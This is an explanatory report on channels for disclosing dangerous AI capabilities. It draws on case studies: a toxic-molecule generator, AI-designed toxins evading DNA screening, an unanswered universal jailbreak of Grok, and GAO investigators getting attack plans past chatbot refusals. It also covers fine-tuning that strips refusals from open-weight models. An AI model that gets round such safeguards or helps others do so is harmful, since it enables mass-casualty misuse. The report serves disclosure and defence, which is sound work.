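# Reporting channels for independent researchers who find dangerous capabilities in AI models

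## Who finds dangerous capabilities, and why reporting them is hard

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could substantially help someone cause mass harm. The usual example is expert-level help with a biological weapon. The companies that build the largest models test for such abilities before release and pay outside evaluators to test as well, and several governments have set up institutes to do the same. Academics, hobbyists and independent red-teamers (people who deliberately probe a model for harmful abilities or failures) also look for them without being asked. Occasionally one of them finds something serious and has to decide whom to tell. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts, found no clear hub in the US government for voluntary reports of this kind.

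Outsiders matter most where a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights), run them and alter them. Someone testing a closed model sees only what the company's interface allows, while someone who has the weights can train the model further, remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists this wider pool of evaluators among the benefits of openness. But if one of them finds a problem, nobody can withdraw the model.

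### What counts as dangerous

People still borrow a definition from a US order that is no longer in force. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well, "or could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

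1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
2. enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
3. escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the reporting duties it had placed on companies lapsed. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a 2025 state bill on the most advanced models, defines "catastrophic risk" with nearly the same three parts as the order and adds a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The federal order covered models that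 lower the barrier for non-experts, while the California wording covers models that give "expert-level assistance". This difference might matter to a finder, because a model that gives a novice only partial help could meet the federal test but not the California one.

A model met the 2023 definition even if its developer released it with safeguards. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, explained the reason that year, saying that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks but that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can undo the refusals. On this view, a capability is a property of the model's weights, even if the finished product refuses to use it.

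The definition still sets no threshold for a "serious" risk, which is where a finder most needs precision. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained about this independently. Vague terms can lead to too many reports, because people are afraid to stay silent, or too few, because people fear that their report falls outside whatever legal protection exists. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap, accessible tools already provide. To show that a capability is new, a finder therefore also has to test other models and check ordinary sources, which takes much more work than noticing an alarming answer.

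### Capability, jailbreak, flaw and incident

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It is direct evidence about the safeguards but only indirect evidence about the model's capabilities, because a jailbroken model may give a confident answer that is useless in a laboratory. When a company blocks a particular jailbreak, the model still has the underlying ability. An open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse does not need a jailbreak.

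*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reporting systems and a design for a new one, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a violation. A dangerous capability fits neither definition very well. It isn't an incident, since nothing has happened yet. It is a flaw only if it breaks one of the developer's policies, and whether it does is unclear if the capability appears only in a copy of the model that the finder has altered.

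These distinctions matter because organizations decide which reports to accept by type. Those that collect incident reports may not accept a warning about something that hasn't happened, and those that collect software bugs may not accept one about biology. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that ordinary security failures were in scope 91% of the time, harmful output 45% and jailbreaks 27%. Security staff may therefore be applying their rules correctly when they reject a report that a model can help make a pathogen. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, argue for a separate category for capabilities because incident reports come too late for the worst cases. That seems right for CBRN weapons, since the first incident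 could be catastrophic.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software security has a settled way to handle a similar problem. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix or defend first, and the public only after an agreed delay, the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has run such disclosures since 1988. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* the process has six steps:

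1. A researcher discovers a weakness in a program.
2. The researcher reports it to the vendor, meaning the company that makes the program, or to a third party if necessary.
3. The recipient checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue.
4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
5. The parties tell the public about the weakness and the remedy together.
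6. The people who run the program install the fix.

The remedy comes before the announcement because, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* points out, knowledge of a weakness can favor attackers if the people exposed to it have no way to remedy it. The arrangement also gives the researcher some credit for the find and a date after which publication is acceptable.

In their proposal for an early-warning system, O'Brien and colleagues adapted this scheme to AI capabilities, using three roles. The finder is whoever first identifies the capability. The coordinator receives reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them on. Defenders are the organizations that can act, such as a health agency, the model's developer, a cloud provider or a company that makes DNA to order. One organization can hold two roles, as when a developer finds a capability in its own model and restricts access to it. The adapted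 scheme has no separate role for the vendor. In software, one company can usually repair the product, whereas an AI developer is one of several defenders, each of which can provide only part of a remedy.

### What changes when the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone reported a dangerous capability in that model, OpenAI could take down its own copy and publish a safer one,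 but every existing copy would keep working. As Tse and colleagues observe, an update to an open-weight model helps only if downstream users adopt it, and people who want the dangerous version will not adopt the update.

Safeguards built into the weights do not solve this either. Researchers have developed training methods that make a model harder to misuse, but the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed their effects. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a study in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after training did. But a developer can only do this before release, so a report might improve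 the next model without changing the current one.

A report can still give defenders time. O'Brien and colleagues reason that defenders can prepare for a capability before it is misused only if malicious actors either do not know that it exists or have no access to a model that has it. Publishing the weights largely removes the second condition. The cost of running and retraining the very largest models still offers some protection, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload a version for ordinary users to download. Defenders must then rely mainly on malicious actors not knowing about the capability, which lasts only until somebody else runs the same experiment or talks about it.

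The value of early warning depends on who uses it. DNA synthesis companies can tighten their screening of orders, for instance with methods that look beyond similarity to known pathogens. Health agencies can begin work on medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), though this takes far longer. Police and intelligence services can learn what kind of attempt to watch for. Hosting platforms can remove the model or limit who downloads it, although Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often don't carry over to altered copies that users upload. Other developers can check for the same ability in models they have not yet released. A few months' warning may help a great deal if the dangerous step runs through a supplier who can refuse an order, but otherwise it may help rather little, and not every report leads to a defense.

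### The report as a hazard

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2011. A report of a dangerous capability can create several such hazards at once. Just revealing that a particular model has the capability shows attackers where to look, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. Attackers can learn from the training method how to reproduce the capability. The model's answers may be usable instructions, and the altered weights would give attackers the whole capability without their having to train the model.

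The most dangerous parts of a report are also the most convincing. A recipient has to check a report before acting on it, and a claim without evidence looks much like the many false alarms they receive. Software security researchers face the same problem, since the best proof of a weakness is a working attack. But a software patch makes the attack steadily less useful, so the embargo on the details has a natural end. Evidence about an open-weight model can be misused for as long as copies of the model exist and the defenses outside it remain weak, so it isn't clear when, if ever, the details would be safe to publish.

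Storage is another problem. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and they designed their own form so that a reporter can write and download a report without leaving a copy on a server. Weapons information is covered by its own laws, and Longpre and colleagues point out that even holding some kinds of evidence, such as sexual images of children, may be a crime.

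There is also a case for publishing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, showed that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they used language models. The researchers acknowledged that publishing could draw attention to dangerous capabilities, but argued that secrecy would hide a fast-changing risk and slow the development of safeguards. Their argument is persuasive for a general result about many models, but weaker for a report that identifies one downloadable model and one way to retrain it.

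### A doctoral student with a finding

Suppose a doctoral student downloads an open-weight model and trains it further for a research project. The altered model gives what looks like expert-level help with one step in making a pathogen. The student does not work for an AI company, has no security clearance and did not set out to study weapons.

This scenario is plausible. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and the best models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. But a high test score doesn't show that a model's help would work in a laboratory. The student may be unable to tell whether it would, and trying it out could be dangerous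 or illegal. It is also unclear at first whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the student's own training data, which would be a different finding.

| Whom the student tells | What this could achieve | What the student needs and may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Changes to the next release; a warning to other users | A contact who accepts capability reports, and some assurance against legal threats over the altered model |
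| The hosting platform | Removal of the model and its altered copies, or limits on downloads | Evidence strong enough to justify removing a popular model, and a reader there who can judge biology |
| A government agency | A route to health officials, DNA suppliers and investigators | The name of the right office, a secure way to send evidence, and confidence that the report won't make the student a suspect |
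| A journalist | Pressure on a developer or agency that has not answered | A reporter who understands the hazard and will hold back details |
| Everyone, in a paper or post | Quick checking by other researchers; public attention; credit | Expert advice on what to leave out, since nobody can recall a publication |
| No one | No new attention to the capability and no immediate legal exposure | Grounds for believing that nobody else will find it |

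The student could combine several of these options, but the order matters because a private report leaves publication open for later, while publication ends any chance of giving defenders time to prepare before others learn of the capability. A coordinator could take over much of the work, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew of the established ones. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected legal and practical barriers of this sort to push finders toward premature publication or silence, the last two rows of the table. Silence looks safer than publication for the student, and may be safer for everyone for a while, but the model is still available for download, and the next person to retrain it may want to use the capability rather than report it.

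## Case reports: what finders did with what they found

Since 2020, a few real finders have faced much the same choice as the hypothetical doctoral student and have said publicly what they did. They range from a drug company with about a dozen employees to the auditors of the US Congress. Nearly all were better placed than the student to get a hearing, because they had an invitation, a senior post, a contract or legal authority.

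### Forty thousand molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare diseases. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Spiez Laboratory invited the company to speak at its biennial conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Spiez is the Swiss government's institute for protection against such weapons. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never thought about such misuse. They had a model that proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones, and they changed it to seek toxic ones instead.

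The software, running on a 2015 Mac, took less than six hours to produce about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in its training data. The now-famous figure of 40,000 is an accurate count of computer predictions. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the researchers did not check whether a chemist could make them. Urbina told The Verge in March 2022 that some would be false positives.

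Ekins and Urbina stopped there because they worried that they had already crossed an ethical line. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right to go no further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefense at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programs had repeatedly failed at things that looked possible in theory, and that regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software helped. Because they had stopped, Ekins and Urbina could not answer her. Responsible finders will often be in this position, because they shouldn't run the experiment that would convince a skeptic.

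The team first presented the result in 2021, to the conference's mix of scientists and disarmament experts, and then debated whether to publish. Urbina recalled that they had found no discussion of the risk in the literature but didn't want to give bad actors the idea. They decided that some adversary had probably thought of it already or soon would. Urbina also said that they "were told basically to withhold some of the specifics", but did not say by whom. The published commentary left out details that the journal's reviewers had been able to see. Two of its four authors came from outside the company: Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who wrote in a personal capacity.

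The commentary appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and attracted a lot of attention. According to WRAL TechWire, a local business news site, Ekins then met with the White House science office, the CIA, the Department of Defense and the State Department. American officials seem to have learned of the work from the journal and the press, at least a year after the invitation, and no office had been set up to receive such a report.

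Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors noticed the gap. Along with waiting lists and controlled access for sensitive models, they suggested that a hotline to the authorities might be valuable for reporting a lapse or anyone developing toxic molecules for non-therapeutic purposes. Both uses concern somebody's conduct. A finder like the student would be reporting what a model can do, so even this hotline might not have been meant for them.

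### A repair before the announcement

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that in the fall of 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry that open-source AI tools could redesign a toxin so that this software would miss it. He, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein scientist David Baker used AI to produce variants of one toxin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that they sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies and that virtually all of the sequences passed the screening.

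The team borrowed its next steps from computer security. It contacted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, and alerted biosecurity experts in federal agencies, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The researchers described the weakness in public only after working on patches. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), came out in *Science* on October 2, about two years after the first test. It reports that they worked with four commercial DNA companies to test and repair the software. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* adds that suppliers around the world received the improvements, and that the journal agreed to "a modified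 approach to peer review".

*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a review from June 2026, reports that for certain proteins every AI-made variant had escaped at least one screening system, and that the patched software flagged 97% of the variants but missed the rest. In July 2026 the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the weaknesses of any method that judges an order by its sequence.

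This case is the closest of these to coordinated disclosure as software researchers practice it, and the most useful for thinking about open-weight models. Nobody could recall the open-source design tools, but the team could still act because a person who wants to use such a design usually has to order DNA, and a supplier can refuse the order. It also helped that suppliers took part in the project. The 2026 paper lists affiliations with the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and with RTX BBN, which makes screening software.

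Few independent researchers could have organized this. Horvitz had a senior post at one of the world's largest companies, a famous collaborator, and two years to finish the work. A student with the same result might have struggled to get a reply from the consortium, let alone a joint paper. The long timeline was also a risk, because anyone who had the same idea could have used the gap until suppliers installed the patches.

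### An automatic reply

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, found a "universal" jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. In October 2025 he reported it to xAI, the maker of Grok, at the company's email address for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated message, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an article published ten months after his report.

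This account gives only one side. The company, now called SpaceXAI, may have read the report and changed the model without telling Barton-Cooper. It may also have found the evidence hard to judge, since he had sensibly removed the most dangerous parts, which would have been the most persuasive. The guidance itself may not have worked, since a chatbot's instructions can be clear but wrong. But without a reply, he couldn't know whether the weakness still existed, and a finder needs to know that before deciding whether to warn anyone else or publish.

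Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that overworked or disorganized staff may not fully explain xAI's silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. The incentive is real in principle, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that it influenced xAI. It is also a rather weak reason to ignore an email, because the unanswered email is a record that the company received a warning.

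### Transcripts for a newspaper

In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that chatbots had given scientists detailed help with biological weapons. One of the scientists was David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University. According to *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Wilkins's summary of the article, an AI company had hired Relman to look for weaknesses in a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to engineer a pathogen and use it in an attack, and Relman said that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company made some changes at his suggestion, but he considered them insufficient.

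Unlike most finders, Relman therefore had a developer that had asked for his findings and was paying for them. He went to the press anyway, after the company gave a response he thought inadequate. Finders often want a channel because they expect whoever receives their findings to act on them, but here the company knew and still disagreed with Relman about how much to do. Wilkins mentions no report to a government office, though Relman may have made one privately.

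Relman named neither the pathogen nor the company. Wilkins writes that he was afraid of inspiring someone to try it. StrategyPage's *Chatbots Do Biological Warfare*, another secondhand account, says that a confidentiality agreement kept the researcher from naming the chatbot. Both could be true if he withheld the pathogen's name out of fear and the company's because of the agreement. Without those names, defenders could not use his public warning to check the chatbot or prepare for the particular disease.

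More than a dozen experts shared transcripts, according to StrategyPage, and the developers disputed what the transcripts meant. Alex Sanderford, who leads safety policy at Anthropic, told the *Times* that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI said this kind of expert testing did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, summarizes what appears to be the same coverage. It adds that developers said many of the tests had used earlier models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests. It also reports that experts found technical errors in one of the longer answers.

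Sanderford's distinction is fair, and the errors support it. On the other side, Wilkins cites a 2025 report in which the research organization RAND concluded that models released in 2024 could "meaningfully contribute" to the development of biological weapons. A newspaper can print both positions but cannot decide between them, because that would take the full transcripts, access to the same model and laboratory experience. A coordinator would need roughly the same things. The reply about earlier models would also be weak for an open-weight model, because its old versions stay in use.

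### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, partly because of a jailbreak. Mythos 5 was so capable at cyber operations that Anthropic had at first given it only to selected defenders, in a collaboration called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, had launched only days before the withdrawal. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, one that worked only for a limited kind of request. It restored access on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government.

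The public accounts don't identify who found the jailbreak or explain how the government learned of it, though these details would matter most to a finder (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*; Barton-Cooper and Gleave). An outside researcher, a competitor, a customer or the government's own testers could have found it, and each possibility would mean something different for the student. If an outsider reported it, this would be the clearest example of officials acting on an outsider's report.

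Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, compares the episode to a "pickup game". The two sides had no agreed facts and no standard process, so they improvised the rules. They evidently disagreed about severity. Anthropic treated the jailbreak's narrowness as a reason for restraint, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous if it applies to a high-risk subject. Without an agreed severity scale, a finder can't predict whether a report will be ignored or lead to the shutdown of a product used worldwide.

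Anthropic later opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone could use without signing an NDA, while its program for CBRN findings kept its restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since they see no difference in the severity of the risk that would explain it. The timing fits their explanation. Companies may also have learned from the shutdown that an outsider's finding can interrupt their business for weeks. Some will make reports easier to submit, but others may prefer not to receive them.

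### When the finder is the government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, ran tests in the spring of 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators randomly assigned two of them to a bombing scenario and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform produced what the agency considered a feasible plan in under 12 hours. Each also refused, removed text or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around this with common techniques.

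GAO checked the results more thoroughly than most finders can. Its staff visited sites and interviewed specialists, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another ignored high walls that would have hidden the targets, Mascaro (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

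The investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, which is enough to show that the safeguards could fail but not how often, and gives little basis for comparing the companies' safeguards. The experiment also dealt with explosives, drones and firearms, where the barriers are lower than for a biological weapon. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but stressed that the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. By Tse and colleagues' standard, any added risk would therefore come from the speed, which probably matters a lot for an impulsive attacker working alone and much less for a group with months to prepare.

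GAO released its report publicly on November 18, about seven months after the tests. In the meantime, it interviewed officials at all four companies and collected their written comments, which it printed with the report. It withheld details that might help an attacker and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan, though it shared findings with companies that asked. Mascaro quotes Anthropic as saying "we take the finding seriously", but the company added that it could not verify the results. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. Such responses are common, and GAO received them despite its official standing.

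GAO did get answers, however. SpaceXAI, which had sent Barton-Cooper only an automated message, sent GAO written comments. As an auditor that works for Congress, GAO already has a channel to people who can change the law. Hassan, who was about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, announced that one of her first hearings in January 2027 would deal with AI risks.

### Private contacts and the press

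Apart from GAO's audit, none of these disclosures followed an established procedure for AI. The other finders improvised, and their options depended heavily on whom they knew.

| Finder | Route | Timing | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborations Pharmaceuticals | Conference, then journal | Invited in 2020; published in March 2022 | Meetings with four parts of the US government |
| Microsoft-led team | DNA suppliers and federal experts, then journal | October 2023 to October 2025 | Patched screening software |
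| Barton-Cooper | Company's email address | October 2025; unanswered in August 2026 | Automated reply |
| Relman | Company that hired him, then newspaper | Public in April 2026 | Some changes, which he thought insufficient |
| Unidentified finder of the Fable jailbreak | Unknown | Access cut on June 12, 2026 and restored on June 30 | Withdrawal of two models; later a reporting program |
| GAO | Companies and Congress | Spring to November 2026 | Written replies; planned hearings |

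Of the finders whose names are known, the one who had only a published address got the worst response. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, say they have had to approach people on the right teams personally to draw attention to their findings. Gleave knows many of these people because FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers before release. Even so, such contacts seem to do little reliably beyond getting a report read. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies listen but dispute the severity of the findings, set their own timetable for fixing the problems and don't promise to act.

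Private contacts are also a poor basis for a reporting system. A student at a less well-known university has few of them, and the channel is lost when a contact changes jobs. Informal messages leave little record of who knew what. They usually reach only one company, even though the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. For an open-weight model, the people who most need to know may not work for the developer.

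Journalists can get a company to answer in public, which a private report often fails to do, and experienced journalists will hold back dangerous details. In Ekins's case, publicity apparently got officials to engage. But a newspaper isn't set up to send technical evidence securely to a DNA supplier or to arrange for several companies to fix a problem before the story runs. Its interest also depends on how frightening the story is, which may have little to do with how much risk the model adds.

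Some finders publish their findings themselves instead of going through a journalist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X because the alternative is a program whose NDA might silence them indefinitely. Posting gives the finder credit and may force a quick repair, but everyone else learns of the weakness when the company does. These cases offer little guidance on open-weight models, because every chatbot in them ran on its developer's servers. The Microsoft-led team's approach, repairing a defense outside the model, is the only one in the table that would still work after the weights were public.

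### Finders who stay silent

Public cases are a biased sample of what finders do. A case usually becomes public because the finder was angry, wanted credit, or belonged to an institution that had a reason to publish. Researchers who reported a problem, received a polite answer and saw it fixed have much less reason to write about it, as do those who noticed something alarming and never reported it.

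The distortion could be large. Suppose companies receive 100 reports and handle 90 of them well. Five of the ten people they treated badly complain in public, and two of the other 90 describe their good experience. The public would know of seven cases, five of them failures, even though the companies had failed only one reporter in ten. The bias can also run the other way, since a company is more likely to publicize a problem it helped to solve. Nobody knows which effect is larger for AI, so it would be a mistake to infer from Barton-Cooper's experience that most reports go unanswered, or from Microsoft's that most capable teams succeed.

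These cases leave out people who never report. Urbina's team searched the literature and found nobody discussing their idea, which could mean either that nobody had thought of it or that those who had were keeping quiet. The team almost didn't publish its own work. There are also some signs of reluctance among jailbreakers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". They mention a warning from Anthropic that people without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market, which would also leave no public trace.

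Companies could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing how many reports they receive, how many they confirm and how long fixes take. These figures would include reports that succeeded or failed without publicity, but not findings that nobody reported. An anonymous survey of people who test models could uncover some of those, though the people with the most to hide would be the least likely to answer.

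## Surveys of company and independent channels

Researchers without private contacts depend on the channels that companies and independent coordinators advertise, and many AI companies advertise none. Piao and colleagues surveyed 264 vendors and found that 96 had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 mentioned AI-specific problems anywhere in their policies, and jailbreaks were rarely in scope.

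Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. Forty-six, typically companies that provide models, stated which AI reports they would and would not accept. Another 115, many of them makers of generative AI applications, accepted reports but did not mention AI, so a finder has to guess whether AI reports are covered. The remaining 103 rejected AI reports or had no channel. The team also compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the policies dealt mainly with technical weaknesses. The sample came from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, so it covers companies that sell products and would miss, for example, a university group that posts a model online.

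### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues examined fewer channels in more detail, choosing 12 prominent reporting systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran four of them, and three belonged to the security organizations CERT/CC, MITRE (a nonprofit) and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The other five came from AI incident databases and bodies such as Mozilla and the OECD. The team read the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. In the summer of 2025 it also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Some of the security researchers in this group tried an early version of the team's own form on real flaws they had found.

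Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The shortest form, for security reports to OpenAI, had 7 fields, and the longest, MITRE's, had 53. These counts are already a little out of date. By May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure program, one of the three systems that allowed anonymity, had closed to new reports and was sending finders to the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report (Anthropic, 2026).

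From the forms and the consultations, Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

1. **Finders can't easily discover the channels.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, or which route suited which flaw. They were also unsure about anonymity and about when they could publish.
2. **Each system has its own scope and categories.** Google, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability program.
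3. **The forms often omit what recipients need.** Developers want to know the exact version of a model and how the finder reached it, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients consider critical for judging urgency.
4. **Recipients rarely pass reports on.** Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the same flaw probably affects both.
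5. **Finders get little guidance when the evidence itself may be illegal to hold.**

The fourth problem takes up a lot of finders' time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

Of the 12 systems compared, 0DIN is the best match for a report about a dangerous capability in somebody else's open-weight model. It is Mozilla's bounty and disclosure platform for AI flaws, and it puts finders in touch with the affected vendors. The four company systems accept reports only about the company's own products. Of the other eight, five, including 0DIN, accept what Longpre and colleagues call a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and a dangerous capability fits this definition well. But one of the five, the OECD's system, is a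 framework that some governments use internally, with no public form. Three more are public databases, which are the wrong place for anything that might help someone build a weapon.

### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues designed their own system, FLARE-AI, to feed the existing channels instead of competing with them. The reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
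2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form ends and directs them to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two questions determine which of four kinds of report the person is writing and which questions come next. Someone reporting an accidental failure, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. This was a compromise between the finders, who wanted a short form, and the recipients, who wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

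By default the server keeps no copy. The reporter downloads the finished report as a structured file that other organizations' software can read, sort and convert into their own categories. The reporter may stop there or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, with the most likely ones already ticked. Contact details are optional, but the technical appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the required items, so it isn't entirely clear how anonymous a report would be once it left the site.

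The system was still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues released it on July 1, 2026. They said it delivered reports only to a few unnamed organizations that had agreed to receive them. For any other recipient, the reporter got a file and a list of places to send it. The file saves typing, but most of the system's benefit depends on organizations connecting to it and reading the reports.

### A report's path through CERT/CC

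Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one recipient connected to FLARE-AI, VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC receives reports of software flaws and discusses them with vendors. Specialists from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security incidents review the FLARE-AI reports that arrive there. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build the model into other products. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, and publish a notice.

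A finder can reach more vendors by reporting to CERT/CC. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI incident team, points out that someone who notices a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products share it. CERT/CC can check, and it already has contacts at many of the companies.

Finders can also report directly to CERT/CC, with or without a VINCE account, but they can't follow the progress of a case without one. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, they may use a pseudonym, and the center suggests a free webmail account for anyone who would rather not share their usual address. The center passes contact details to vendors unless the reporter asks it not to.

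The rest of the form is meant for software. The reporter gives a product name and version, explains what an attacker needs, and attaches a proof of concept if possible. These fields suit a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot fairly well but suit the doctoral student's finding badly. Only the student has the version tested, and the "attack" is a training run that anyone with the weights could repeat.

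A report to CERT/CC may also never reach the government. CISA sponsors the center, but according to a notice on the center's form, CISA planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, and to require that all vulnerability reports meant for the agency go there after November 17. FLARE-AI's designers list CISA as a possible destination for the system's reports, but neither they nor Carnegie Mellon University name any government office that already receives them.

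### A weapons finding in FLARE-AI

Suppose the student opens FLARE-AI and answers that nobody has suffered harm, that someone could misuse the capability, and that the finding has nothing to do with child abuse. These answers would presumably lead to an ordinary vulnerability report, with fields for the steps to reproduce the flaw and for files of evidence. Recipients need this material for most flaws, but in this case it is what the student should be most careful about sending to anyone.

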